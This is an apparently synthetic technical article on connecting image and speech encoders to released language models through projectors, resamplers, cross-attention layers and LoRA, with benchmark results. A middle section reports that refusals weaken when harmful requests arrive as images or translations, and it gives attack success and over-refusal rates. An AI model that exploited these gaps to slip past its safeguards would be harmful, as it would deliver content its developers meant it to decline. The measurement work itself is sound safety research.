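# Adding Vision and Audio to Released Language Models with Small Adapters

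## Language models, encoders and what an adapter joins

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one word piece at a time. Some developers publish their models' trained weights, or parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how the network behaves. Anyone may then download, run and modify these released models. Some of them accept only text. To make one answer questions about photographs or recordings, a developer can connect it to an encoder, a separately trained network that turns an image or a sound into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). The connection is a small trained module called an adapter, and adding one is cheaper than training a new model. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides vision-language models into the same parts: a visual encoder, a language model that does most of the reasoning, and a mechanism that joins them. The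 adapter can be far smaller than the language model. GLM-5.2 has 743 billion parameters, and one adapter for it has about 50 million.

A released chat model also has behaviours that its developer trained into it, such as refusing to help with crimes, and people who attach an image encoder seldom intend to change them. The practice therefore raises the questions of which properties of a released model an outsider can change this way with little compute, and which change without anyone intending it.

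### From word pieces to vectors

Before a language model processes a sentence, a tokenizer cuts it into word pieces, or tokens, from a fixed list. An embedding function then replaces each token with a vector of fixed length, called its embedding. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues, 2021) uses a seven-billion-parameter model with a list of 32,000 tokens and embeddings of 4,096 numbers each. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. Each layer first applies self-attention, which mixes information from earlier positions into the vector at each position, and then a small feed-forward network, which transforms each position's vector separately. Finally, the model computes a score for every token on the list, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

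Write $y_1, y_2, \dots$ for the tokens, $t_i$ for the embedding of $y_i$, and $f$ for everything the layers do. The probability of the next token is then

$$p(y_l \mid y_1, \dots, y_{l-1}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(f(t_1, \dots, t_{l-1})\big)_{y_l}$$

Training adjusts the weights so that the model assigns high probability to the token that actually comes next at each point in a huge body of text. The model generates text by picking a token from its predicted distribution, appending it to the text and running again.

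Adapters depend on $f$ taking vectors, not words, as input. $f$ accepts any list of 4,096 numbers in the sequence, whether or not it came from the embedding function. Most such lists would lead to nonsense, so training an adapter means searching for a rule that turns pictures or sounds into vectors from which the existing layers produce sensible output.

### What the encoders supply

The image encoder in many of these systems comes from CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). CLIP was trained on 400 million images and the texts that accompanied them on the internet, so nobody had to label the images by hand. It consists of two networks trained together, one for images and one for texts, each of which outputs a single vector. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs. The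 training objective rewarded a small angle between an image's vector and the vector of its own text, and large angles between the image's vector and those of the other 32,767 texts in the batch.

The resulting vectors capture the sort of content that people mention when they write about pictures. CLIP correctly classified 76.2% of the photographs in the ImageNet test without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training examples. It did poorly at counting objects and judging the distance to the nearest car. These weaknesses matter when the encoder is joined to a language model, because an adapter cannot restore details that the encoder has dropped.

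Adapters mostly use CLIP's vectors for parts of the picture rather than its single summary vector. A Vision Transformer, the type of network in the larger CLIP encoders, cuts the image into square patches and computes one vector for each. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, gives 256 vectors. OpenAI trained the largest of CLIP's Vision Transformers for 12 days on 256 graphics processors and then released the model for anyone to use.

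The usual counterpart for speech is Whisper. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained it on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet, cut into 30-second segments. Whisper's encoder processes the sound and its decoder writes the transcript. The two learned together by predicting the words. The encoder starts from a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each of 80 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. An early layer moves forward two columns at a time, so the encoder outputs one vector per 20 milliseconds, or 1,500 for a full segment. An adapter needs only the encoder.

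Each vector from the largest Whisper model has 1,280 numbers, while the language model described above takes vectors of 4,096. The simplest adapter that converts one to the other is a single 1,280 by 4,096 matrix. It has about 5.2 million weights, less than a thousandth of the language model's seven billion. An adapter whose output is placed in the input sequence alongside word embeddings is called a projector. Its output vectors are called image tokens or audio tokens, although they do not correspond to any entry in the list of word pieces.

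### Frozen weights and LoRA

Anyone training an adapter has to decide whether to freeze the language model, which means leaving its weights unchanged. A frozen model still takes part in training. The error in its predicted caption is passed back through its layers to work out which direction each number in the image tokens should change to reduce the error. Training then uses these directions to update only the adapter's weights.

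The alternative is to tune the language model too, either in full or by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096, LoRA trains only 131,072. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* that low-rank modules of this type act on all tokens, including text. Unlike a frozen model, a model with LoRA matrices attached can therefore answer a plain text question differently from before.

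### Frozen, the system of 2021

Tsimpoukelli and colleagues at DeepMind showed early on, with a system called Frozen, that an unchanged language model could use image vectors. They trained an image encoder from scratch, converted its output into two vectors of 4,096 numbers, and put these before the caption, as if they were two words the model had already read. Two vectors worked better than one or four. Training used about three million captioned images and took about 12 hours. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) later started with an already trained CLIP encoder and at first trained only the projector.

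Frozen was trained only on captions, but it could also answer questions. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, it got 29.5% right with no examples and 38.2% with four examples in the prompt. Because many of these questions have a likely answer that can be guessed without the picture, the DeepMind group trained a second version on blacked-out images as a control. It scored 26.2% and 33.3%, so seeing the image added about three points with no examples and five with four. A specialist system trained on the benchmark's own data reached 73.8%.

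Facts from the text training did carry over. Shown an aeroplane and asked who invented it, Frozen could name the Wright brothers, though the published samples were each picked from about five attempts. On OKVQA, whose questions call for outside knowledge, Frozen rose from 5.9% with no examples to 12.6% with four, while a version built on a 400-million-parameter language model reached only 6.6%. Frozen could also learn made-up names for two kinds of object from a few pictures and apply them to a new picture. It got up to 58.9% correct, where chance is 50%, but did no better than chance with five kinds.

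When the group tuned the language model along with the encoder, accuracy on VQAv2 fell to 24.0% and 29.2%, below that of the blind version. They attribute the drop to the model losing some of its generality, since three million captions are far less text than it had originally learned from. This result comes from one model and one small set of captions, and many later builders have improved their results by tuning the language model.

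### Adding sight later or training on everything at once

A developer with enough computing power can avoid joining separate models by using native multimodal pre-training. *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines this as training a single model from scratch on mixed text and images, so that both share the same weights throughout. According to *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the dominant method is still to join a finished language model to an encoder with a projection layer and then train further.

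The native route seems to reduce language skill only slightly. Wu and colleagues estimated that, to predict text as well as a text-only model, a mixed model needs 4.7% more computation with one image token for every ten text tokens, and 16.9% more with three. Studies disagree about whether the native route improves vision. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) reported that models without a separate encoder beat models with one at every size tried, by a margin that shrank as the models grew. Brown and colleagues found instead that encoder-free models needed about three times the computation to match models with encoders. They suspect that the earlier experiments trained the encoder too slowly and judged the models by an average that mostly reflected text.

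Another test by Brown and colleagues is more relevant to someone starting from a released model. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on a trillion tokens of text, then continued on a mixture of text and images. A ready-made CLIP-style encoder did worse than an encoder trained from scratch together with the language model, mainly at reading text and charts in images. But the better-performing approach used as much computation as training on another 330 billion tokens and retrained the language model, which is far more training than 12 hours and three million captions.

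### How refusal gets into a model

Training a language model only to continue text does not teach it to refuse requests. Refusal takes further training on unsafe requests, as *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) points out.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of a released model that many later safety tests used, describes the model's safety training in detail. Annotators first wrote requests meant to provoke bad answers, along with safe answers to them, and Meta trained the model on these. After a few thousand such demonstrations, annotators instead compared several answers to the same request and chose the safest. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and Meta trained the chat model further to give answers that the reward model scored highly. In the last step, context distillation, the model answered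 provocative requests under an added instruction to be safe and responsible, then trained on its own answers with the instruction removed. When asked for a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars, an early version wrote one about a traveller robbed of a wallet and phone, while the later version declined and explained why.

The annotators tried misspellings, role play, false premises and languages other than English, all in text because the model accepted nothing else. Models that accept images still lack comparable safety training on images, because unsafe images paired with suitable answers are much harder to collect. D'Incà and colleagues conclude that these models' refusals come mostly from the language model inside them.

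There is reason to doubt that refusals carry over to unfamiliar input. Translation is a mild test because it changes only the form of the request. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested released models on 200 harmful requests in English and then in translation, across 60 languages in all. Olmo 3.1 gave harmful answers to none of the English requests and 13.7% of the translated ones. Llama 3.3's rate of harmful answers fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% in translation, so the effect of translation varies by model.

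*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six adapted models and four natively multimodal ones. When the text contained the harmful request, half the models refused more than 90% of the time, whatever the image. In a second test, the text was neutral and asked for the steps of the activity in the image, so only the image was harmful. Every model refused less often when the image showed a harmful scene than when it showed the harmful request in writing. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, refused 57.8% of the time for scenes and 89.2% for written requests. Part of the difference may be failure to recognise the scene, but the natively multimodal models showed the same pattern, so joint training alone does not make models refuse harmful scenes as often as written requests.

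### Counting refusals

Suppose a chat model receives 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. It refuses 90 of the harmful ones, gives a harmful answer to 6, and answers the other 4 harmlessly, for example by writing a firm complaint when asked for a threatening letter. It also refuses 8 of the harmless ones. Its refusal rate on harmful requests is 90%, its attack success rate is 6%, and its over-refusal rate is 8%.

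Suppose the attack success rate rises to 20% after someone attaches an encoder. If over-refusal has also dropped to 1%, the model's refusal threshold may have moved, so that it refuses fewer requests of every kind. If over-refusal is still 8%, the model has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The attack success rate alone is not enough to determine which change occurred.

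*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) compares over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 released models. Over-refusal is the probability that a model refuses a harmless request. Harmful compliance, also called the attack success rate, is the probability that it gives an unsafe answer to a harmful request. The models varied on both measures, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

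| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The first two rows look like a tradeoff between caution and willingness. Qwen does well on both and Airavata does badly on both, which a threshold alone could not produce.

The answers must also be judged harmful or harmless, usually by a second language model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) shows that a judge distorts the comparison between systems if it errs differently on each. In a worked example, the judge's mistakes raise the expected attack success rate to 60% for one system and lower it to 46% for another. Rates from separate studies are therefore a poor basis for ranking systems. Comparing one model before and after adaptation, with the same requests and the same judge, is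 much safer, though a change in the model's style of answering could still cause the judge to misclassify answers.

Such a comparison can also show why an adapted system refuses fewer harmful requests. A language model with frozen weights computes the same probabilities for a text-only request as it did at release, so if the adapted system answers harmful requests more often, the new kind of input must be responsible. Tuning the weights, with LoRA or in full, can weaken refusals even on text-only requests.

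## The projector: from image patches to vectors the language model reads

Many image adapters follow the design of LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant). Liu and colleagues built it in 2023 by connecting a CLIP encoder to Vicuna, a released chat model, with a single matrix as the projector.

### One photograph through LLaVA

One of LLaVA's test photographs shows a man ironing clothes on the back of a car in city traffic. The question is "What is unusual about this image?"

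The system first resizes the picture to the size the encoder accepts. The original LLaVA used 224 by 224 pixels, and LLaVA-1.5 uses 336 by 336, the size assumed here. The encoder cuts the picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. Each patch enters as 588 numbers (196 pixels with three colour values each) and leaves as a vector of 1,024 numbers. Self-attention mixes information between patches, so the vector for a patch of yellow paint can also reflect that the paint is on a car.

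Write $z_1, \dots, z_{576}$ for these vectors and $Z$ for the whole set. The projector multiplies each one by the same matrix $W$:

$$h_i = W z_i, \quad \text{or for all patches at once} \quad H = WZ$$

$W$ has 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns, so each of the 4,096 numbers in $h_i$ is a weighted sum of the 1,024 numbers in $z_i$. The projector applies $W$ to each patch vector separately, so 576 vectors become 576 image tokens in the same order, and no information moves between patches.

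LLaVA then joins the image tokens and the question's embeddings into one sequence. In training, Liu and colleagues put the image before the first question in some examples and after it in others, at random. With the image in front, and $t_1, \dots, t_{l-1}$ standing for the embeddings of the question and of the answer so far, the next token has the probability

$$p(y_l \mid \text{image}, y_1, \dots, y_{l-1}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(f(h_1, \dots, h_{576}, t_1, \dots, t_{l-1})\big)_{y_l}$$

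This is the formula for plain text with 576 extra vectors at the start. If the question takes ten word pieces, 576 of the 586 vectors the language model receives come from the image. LLaVA answered that the man was ironing on the back of a minivan or van, which is not a typical place to do it.

Liu and colleagues compare training $W$ with the language model frozen to training a "visual tokenizer" for that model. $W$ contains 1,024 × 4,096 weights, about 4.2 million, or 0.06% of a seven-billion-parameter language model. Its dimensions depend on the sizes of the vision encoder's output vectors and the language model's embeddings. *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes a projector for a larger language model with 5,120-number embeddings, which turns a 576 by 1,024 table into a 576 by 5,120 one. A projector trained for one language model therefore may not fit another, and even where the sizes match, the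 new model may use its input space differently.

### A second layer

For LLaVA-1.5, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, replaced the single matrix with a small network of two layers:

$$h_i = W_2 \, g(W_1 z_i + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $b_1$ and $b_2$ are vectors of trainable constants, and $g$ is the GELU function, applied to each number separately. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. Without $g$, the two matrices would multiply out to a single matrix, and the second layer would add nothing. Adding $g$ lets the projector transform vectors from different regions of the encoder's space in different ways. The outputs of a single matrix all lie in a flat, 1,024-dimensional slice of the language model's 4,096-dimensional input space, while those of the two-layer projector can lie in a curved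 one.

According to *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), $W_1$ maps 1,024 dimensions to 4,096, and $W_2$ maps 4,096 to 4,096. $W_1$ has 4.2 million weights and $W_2$ has 16.8 million, so the projector has about 21 million in total, only 0.3% of the language model's size.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of the second layer with the training data unchanged. Accuracy on GQA, a set of short-answer questions about photographs, rose from 46.8% to 47.3%. The score on MME, which consists of yes/no questions, rose from 1,323.8 to 1,355.2. The score on MM-Vet, which uses open-ended questions, rose from 26.3 to 27.8. These gains are small compared with the effect of better data. Adding one set of question-answer pairs to the training mixture had already raised the MME score from 809.6 to 1,197.0.

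The language model's weights were also trainable in these runs, so the model could adjust to the simpler projector's output. The choice of projector seems to matter more when the language model is frozen and cannot adjust.

### Fewer image tokens

Every image token passes through every layer of the language model. Self-attention also compares each position with all earlier ones, so cutting 576 tokens to 144 reduces the comparisons among image tokens about sixteenfold. Several designs therefore shorten the sequence of image tokens before it reaches the language model.

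Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *BLIP-2*, did this with a module called the Querying Transformer, or Q-Former. It holds 32 query vectors, which are ordinary trained weights and start out the same for every image. Each query gathers information from all the patches through cross-attention. In simplified form, query $q_j$ computes

$$o_j = \sum_i a_{ji} \, V z_i, \qquad a_{ji} = \mathrm{softmax}_i\big(q_j \cdot K z_i\big)$$

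where $K$ and $V$ are trained matrices. The weights $a_{ji}$ add up to one over the patches, so $o_j$ is a weighted average of the transformed patch vectors, with the most weight on the patches that best match the query. The Q-Former repeats this step in every other layer and lets the queries exchange information in between. It ends with 32 vectors of 768 numbers, and a linear layer brings these to the language model's width.

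For a 224-pixel image, the largest original CLIP encoder outputs 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers, including one that summarises the whole image. The Q-Former outputs less than a tenth as many numbers, so it has to select what to keep. To train this selection, Li and colleagues first taught the Q-Former, with no language model attached, to match images with their captions, to tell right captions from wrong ones, and to write captions using only what the queries had extracted. This training favours details that captions usually include. They then connected the Q-Former to a frozen language model and continued training on captions.

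The drawbacks are a larger module and more training. The Q-Former has 188 million parameters, nine times as many as LLaVA-1.5's projector, and was trained on 129 million images. Training the largest version took up to nine days on 16 graphics processors. It answered 65.0% of VQAv2 questions correctly without training on them, compared with 29.5% for Frozen two years earlier.

A resampler is any module that uses learned queries in this way, often a smaller one without the separate first stage. It produces a fixed number of image tokens regardless of image size. But these tokens have no built-in spatial order, because each query can gather information from any part of the image. In LLaVA, by contrast, the 25th image token always comes from the first patch in the second row.

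Merging neighbouring patches preserves the image's spatial layout. The projector concatenates the four vectors from each two-by-two block of patches and passes the result through a two-layer network, turning 576 patches into 144 image tokens. Four vectors of 1,024 numbers make 4,096, which is the width of a seven-billion-parameter Vicuna, so the projector need not discard any information. With four-by-four blocks, it must fit 16,384 numbers into 4,096 and has to discard some detail.

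### Comparisons between designs

LLaVA-1.5 beat systems with Q-Formers on most tests. On VizWiz, a set of questions from visually impaired people about their own photographs, the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 scored 50.0%. InstructBLIP, a successor to BLIP-2 with a Vicuna model of the same size, scored 34.5%. Because of such results, Liu and colleagues doubted that resamplers and their long training are necessary. However, LLaVA-1.5 also used larger pictures and a tuned language model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the projector.

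In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, InstructBLIP was asked whether a picture was unusual and told to explain in detail, but it answered only "yes". They suggest that because InstructBLIP kept the language model frozen and tuned only the Q-Former, the image tokens had to control the length of the answer, and the Q-Former may lack the capacity for that.

Fang, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *LLaVA-UHD v4*, comparing a resampler with patch merging using the same encoder, language model, training recipe and number of image tokens. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

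| Reduction in tokens | Training examples | Resampler | Patch merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 4 million | 65.5 | 69.1 |
| 4 times | 8 million | 64.8 | 71.7 |
| 16 times | 4 million | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| 16 times | 8 million | 67.7 | 68.8 |
| 16 times | 16 million | 70.4 | 70.8 |

Merging did better every time, even though the resampler had more parameters at the milder reduction. Fang and colleagues conclude that capacity matters less than whether the spatial layout is built in or has to be learned. The gap of only 0.4 points in the last row fits this account, since 16 million examples may be enough for the resampler to learn most of the layout.

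Newer resamplers may close the gap with far less data. *MS-Resampler* (2026) reports that its design kept 100.4% of the original model's performance with 144 image tokens and LLaVA-1.5's own training data. Patch merging kept 96.9% in one of its settings and less in others. Each of the two papers found an advantage for the module its own system uses, and *MS-Resampler* tested a different kind of resampler, so it is not settled whether merging generally beats queries.

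In *SAVERA* (November 2026), Shen, Shi and colleagues compared the designs with only the connector trainable, which none of the experiments above was designed to do. They froze the encoder and Vicuna-7B and trained six connectors on the same three million captioned images. They tested each on captioning and answering questions about pictures from COCO, a standard collection of photographs. CIDEr measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions that people wrote, with more credit for distinctive words. The table gives CIDEr scores multiplied by 100.

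| Connector | Image tokens | CIDEr | Captions naming an absent object | COCO-QA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear layer | 576 | 28.6 | 21.6% | 21.3% |
| Two layers | 576 | 46.9 | 11.3% | 33.5% |
| Patch merging | 144 | 51.1 | 13.8% | 34.1% |
| Convolution and pooling | 144 | 23.0 | 32.0% | 23.9% |
| 32 learned queries | 32 | 26.3 | 33.7% | 17.7% |
| 64 learned queries | 64 | 19.4 | 31.6% | 17.2% |

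Adding a second layer to the projector raised question accuracy by 12 points here, compared with half a point on GQA in LLaVA-1.5. Patch merging did about as well as the two-layer projector while using a quarter as many tokens.

The low scores of the learned queries are harder to interpret. These were light versions that learned from captions alone, without BLIP-2's 129 million images or its separate first stage of training. Captions were worse with 64 queries than with 32, so poor training is a more likely explanation than too few queries. Still, the results suggest that someone with a few million captions and a frozen language model should start with two layers or merged patches.

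The ranking also depends on the test. On POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether a given object is in the picture, the convolutional connector scored 73.9%, the best of the six, while patch merging scored 57.2%, not far above chance. POPE's scoring counts a reply as "no" only if its first sentence contains a negation. A system that has learned only to write captions, and describes the picture instead of answering, would be marked as answering "yes" every time.

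### Why one matrix can work

It is surprising that a linear layer works at all, because the language model was never trained on images and the encoder may never have been trained on text. A matrix can rotate, stretch and flatten a space, but it keeps straight lines straight. Suppose pictures of cats and dogs differ along some direction in the encoder's space. $W$ can map that direction to one that makes the language model more likely to write "cat" than "dog". The same $W$ has to do this for thousands of distinctions at once, which is possible only if the two networks arrange those distinctions in roughly similar ways.

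Merullo, Castricato and colleagues tested this idea in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022). For each of three frozen image encoders, they trained a single linear layer connecting it to GPT-J, a frozen language model with six billion parameters. The encoders differed in how much language had gone into their training. CLIP had learned from full captions, NF-ResNet from class labels, and BEiT only from filling in hidden parts of pictures. They also had each system describe 37,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal and checked whether the caption named the right animal.

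| Encoder | CIDEr on COCO | Right animal named |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.9 | 59% |
| NF-ResNet | 36.2 | 43% |
| BEiT | 22.3 | 13% |
| NF-ResNet with random weights | 4.8 | 0.4% |

With CLIP, the linear layer beat the group's own version of MAGMA, which scored 47.5 on COCO, even though MAGMA also tunes the encoder and adds trained modules inside the language model. The comparison with the random encoder rules out the possibility that GPT-J was writing plausible captions without using the image.

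Question answering improved less. On VQAv2 with no examples in the prompt, the CLIP version got 33.3% right, against 20.6% for a blind control given no image. With four examples, the CLIP version got 40.3% and the blind control 37.0%. The BEiT version got only 31.7%, so its image tokens made the answers worse than having no image.

When BEiT's captions named the wrong animal, that animal was on average as closely related to the right one as the wrong animals in CLIP's captions were. Merullo and colleagues conclude that BEiT's vectors encode visible properties, such as fur or flippers, but not the categories that words name. To check, they trained classifiers directly on each encoder's vectors, and the BEiT classifiers also usually did worse than the other two encoders' at fine distinctions. When they used a copy of BEiT further trained on image labels, the CIDEr score rose from 22.3 to 51.0.

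Later work casts doubt on part of that conclusion. In *Bridging Vision and Language Spaces with Assignment Prediction*, Park, Lee and Sohn (2024) also trained one linear layer between frozen models, but added an objective. Their method compares the average of an image's projected vectors with the embeddings of all the words in the language model's vocabulary to get a distribution over words. It does the same for the caption, and training pushes each distribution to predict the other. With the same CLIP encoder and the same GPT-J, CIDEr on COCO rose from 54.9 to 75.3. With BEiT and a smaller language model, it reached 50.7, more than double the earlier score. A better objective for $W$ could not have helped this much if BEiT's vectors had contained little information about categories. Some of that information was probably there, but training on captions alone had failed to find the matrix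 that extracts it.

The *SAVERA* experiments give a similar hint. Besides the trained connectors, Shen and colleagues tried a mapping restricted to rotations, computed by matching image vectors to text vectors. It scored 35.5 on CIDEr, above the trained linear layer's 28.6. Since a rotation is a linear map, the linear layer could in principle have done at least as well. Their encoder, DINOv2, was also trained on images without text, so its vectors matched language less closely than CLIP's would. So the large advantage of two layers in that study may not carry over to a CLIP encoder or to a linear layer with a better training objective.

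In *Frozen Transformers in Language Models Are Effective Visual Encoder Layers*, Pang, Xie and colleagues (2023) inserted one frozen layer of LLaMA, a text-only language model, into an image classifier, with trainable linear layers on either side. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 80.6% to 81.7%, and smaller classifiers improved too. This suggests that a layer trained only on text can usefully process image vectors, though the gain is modest and the rest of the classifier was trained with the frozen layer in place.

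Two networks' spaces may match in some regions but not in others. *Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026) fitted linear maps from the input space of one released language model, Gemma 2, to that of another, Gemma 3. A map fitted on text and the output of one speech adapter gave a transcription error rate of 3.3% with that adapter. With a different speech adapter, the rate was 154% (it can exceed 100% because invented words count as errors). Both models had learned from text, so this pair should be among the most likely to match everywhere. By the same logic, a projector fitted to captioned photographs may produce poor image tokens for charts or medical scans, even if the encoder handles them well.

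### Detail that the encoder has dropped

A projector computes $H$ only from $Z$, so two pictures with the same encoder vectors produce the same image tokens, and the language model must respond to both in the same way. This holds for every design above, whatever its size and training. For example, if two street signs have the same encoder vectors after being resized to 336 pixels, the language model can't distinguish them.

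The projector can also make the encoder's information harder to use. Shen and colleagues trained small classifiers on the encoder's vectors and on their system's projected ones. Accuracy at judging objects' relative positions fell from 76.1% before projection to 65.5% after it, and accuracy at counting fell from 57.4% to 52.5%. The information may still have been present in a form that the classifiers could not use. A matrix that maps 1,024 numbers to 4,096 can usually be inverted, so it destroys no information, but a frozen language model cannot learn to invert it. Their system, SAVERA, therefore feeds the original encoder vectors in through a second path and uses them to correct the image tokens. It scored 56.2 on CIDEr and 36.1% on COCO-QA, ahead of all six connectors. When the researchers shuffled the original vectors, its CIDEr score fell to 49.3.

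A larger encoder helps only up to a point. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Bigger Encoders Always Better in Vision Large Models?*, trained two-layer projectors between frozen Vicuna models and CLIP encoders of four sizes. They measured the loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct caption a higher probability. With ten million training pairs and the seven-billion-parameter Vicuna, the loss fell from 2.023 with an encoder of 86 million parameters to 1.932 with 304 million and 1.886 with 632 million, then rose to 1.909 with a billion. The largest encoder was barely better than the next at classifying ImageNet photographs, 78.4% against 78.0%, so its output may have contained little additional useful information. Switching to the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna lowered the loss with every encoder.

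Showing the encoder more pixels can recover details such as small print. LLaVA-1.5-HD, a variant of LLaVA-1.5, cuts a large picture into as many as six tiles, encodes each separately and adds a reduced copy of the whole picture. It also marks the end of each row of patches, because pictures vary in shape and the language model could not otherwise tell where a row ends. With the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, the MM-Vet score rose from 36.1 to 39.4. Fang and colleagues found that, with the same number of image tokens, tiles beat a single large image by 3.6 to 5.5 points on a test of reading text in pictures. LLaVA-1.5-HD, however, uses more tokens than LLaVA-1.5. Six tiles and the reduced copy, at 256 patches each, can produce up to 1,792 image tokens for one picture, about three times as many.

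## Adapters placed inside the language model's layers

A projector puts the image into the input sequence, so every image token passes through every layer of the language model. Another design inserts new layers into the language model that add information from the image to the vectors at text positions. The image itself stays out of the sequence, so the sequence is only as long as the text, however large the image is.

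### Gated cross-attention in Flamingo

DeepMind used this design for Flamingo (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022), a family of three models built from a frozen image encoder and frozen language models of 1.4, 7 and 70 billion parameters. A resampler, trained from scratch, reduces each image to 64 vectors. New blocks between the language model's layers, also trained from scratch, let the model use these vectors as it processes the text.

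Write $x$ for the vector at one text position when it reaches a new block, and $O$ for the image vectors. The block computes

$$x' = x + \tanh(\alpha)\,\mathrm{CrossAttention}(x, O)$$

$$x'' = x' + \tanh(\beta)\,\mathrm{FeedForward}(x')$$

and passes $x''$ to the next frozen layer. Cross-attention works as in the Q-Former, except that the query comes from $x$, so different words can draw on different parts of the image. The gates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are single trainable numbers, and each block has its own pair.

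Tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, and tanh(0) is 0. Alayrac and colleagues set every gate parameter $\alpha$ to 0 before training, so $x''$ equals $x$ whatever random values the new weights hold. Every frozen layer then receives the same vectors as it would without the new blocks, and the model writes the same text. Suppose one number in $x$ is 0.80 and cross-attention would add 0.50 without the gate. With $\alpha = 0$, the result is still 0.80. If training moves $\alpha$ to 0.3, tanh($\alpha$) is about 0.29 and the result is about 0.95.

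A gate at zero can still learn, because the slope of tanh at zero is 1 and the training error can therefore change $\alpha$. In the first step only the gates receive a training signal, because the effect of all the other new weights is multiplied by zero. The other weights begin to learn once the gates have moved.

In the smallest model, the gates quickly moved away from zero in all layers, so starting them at zero protects the language model only at the beginning of training, though it still helped. Alayrac and colleagues trained variants of this model and tested each with four examples in the prompt. They scored each variant as a percentage of the best earlier result, averaged over five benchmarks.

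| Variant | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard, with a new block at every layer | 70.7 |
| No gates | 66.5 |
| A new block at every fourth layer | 68.8 |
| One new block in the middle | 59.8 |
| Language model tuned as well | 62.7 |

Training without gates was also unstable. Placing a block at every fourth layer lowered accuracy only slightly and made training 66% faster, so the larger models have blocks only at every fourth or seventh layer. Tuning the language model lowered the scores, as it had for Frozen.

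Flamingo can also handle several images in one text. Each text position attends only to the last image before it, and earlier images affect it only through the language model's ordinary self-attention. On VQAv2 the largest Flamingo got 56.3% right with no example images and 63.1% with four, far more than Frozen. A year later BLIP-2 scored higher still without examples. The largest Flamingo's new layers have about ten billion parameters, and BLIP-2's Q-Former is about a fiftieth of that size. The two systems differ in language model, training data and prompts, but the result shows that a good score on this test does not require large new layers.

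*LLaMA-Adapter* (2023) uses a lighter design. It adds a few trainable vectors to the attention of selected frozen layers and adds a projected summary of the image to each vector. A zero-initialised gate controls how much these vectors influence the text.

### The vision layers of Llama 3

Meta added vision to Llama 3, its family of released language models, by inserting a cross-attention layer after every fourth layer of the language model (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). In the largest version, which has 405 billion parameters, the new layers add about 100 billion more.

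The image encoder has 850 million parameters. Meta found that encoders trained to match images with texts lose precise information about where things are. The new layers therefore also receive vectors from five earlier stages of the encoder, which brings each patch to 7,680 numbers. Meta kept training the encoder, because this helped the model read text in images, but froze the language model throughout. Training used six billion image-text pairs, followed by about 500 million selected examples, many at higher resolution.

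Meta trained the new layers with the base language model, which had learned only to continue text. It then replaced the base model's weights with the chat version's and continued tuning only the encoder and the new layers. This gave the adapted model the chat version's text behaviour, including its refusals, without further training of the language model. The swap probably works because the chat version is a tuned copy of the base model, so the two models' internal vectors remain similar.

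A larger language model improved scores far more on MMMU, a set of college-level problems with images, than on VQAv2, a set of simple questions about photographs. The versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored 49.6%, 60.6% and 64.5% on MMMU, and 78.0%, 79.1% and 80.2% on VQAv2. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model of the time, scored 56.4% on MMMU.

Meta released two of these models in September 2024 as Llama 3.2. The *Llama 3.2 11B Vision* model card gives their sizes as 10.6 and 88.8 billion parameters. The Llama 3.1 text models inside them have about 8 and 70 billion, so the vision components, including the encoder, add roughly 2.6 and 18 billion. The software skips the new layers when a request has no image, so the newsletter article *Llama Herd Expands* calls Llama 3.2 a drop-in replacement for Llama 3.1 on text tasks.

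### A separate LoRA for each kind of input

Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal combines a projector with changes inside the layers. Its image tokens and audio tokens enter the sequence in the usual way, but the language model also gets one set of LoRA matrices for images and another for sound. The software switches them on according to what the request contains. In simplified form, a layer with the original weight matrix $W$ computes

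$$y = (W + s_V B_V A_V + s_A B_A A_A)\,x$$

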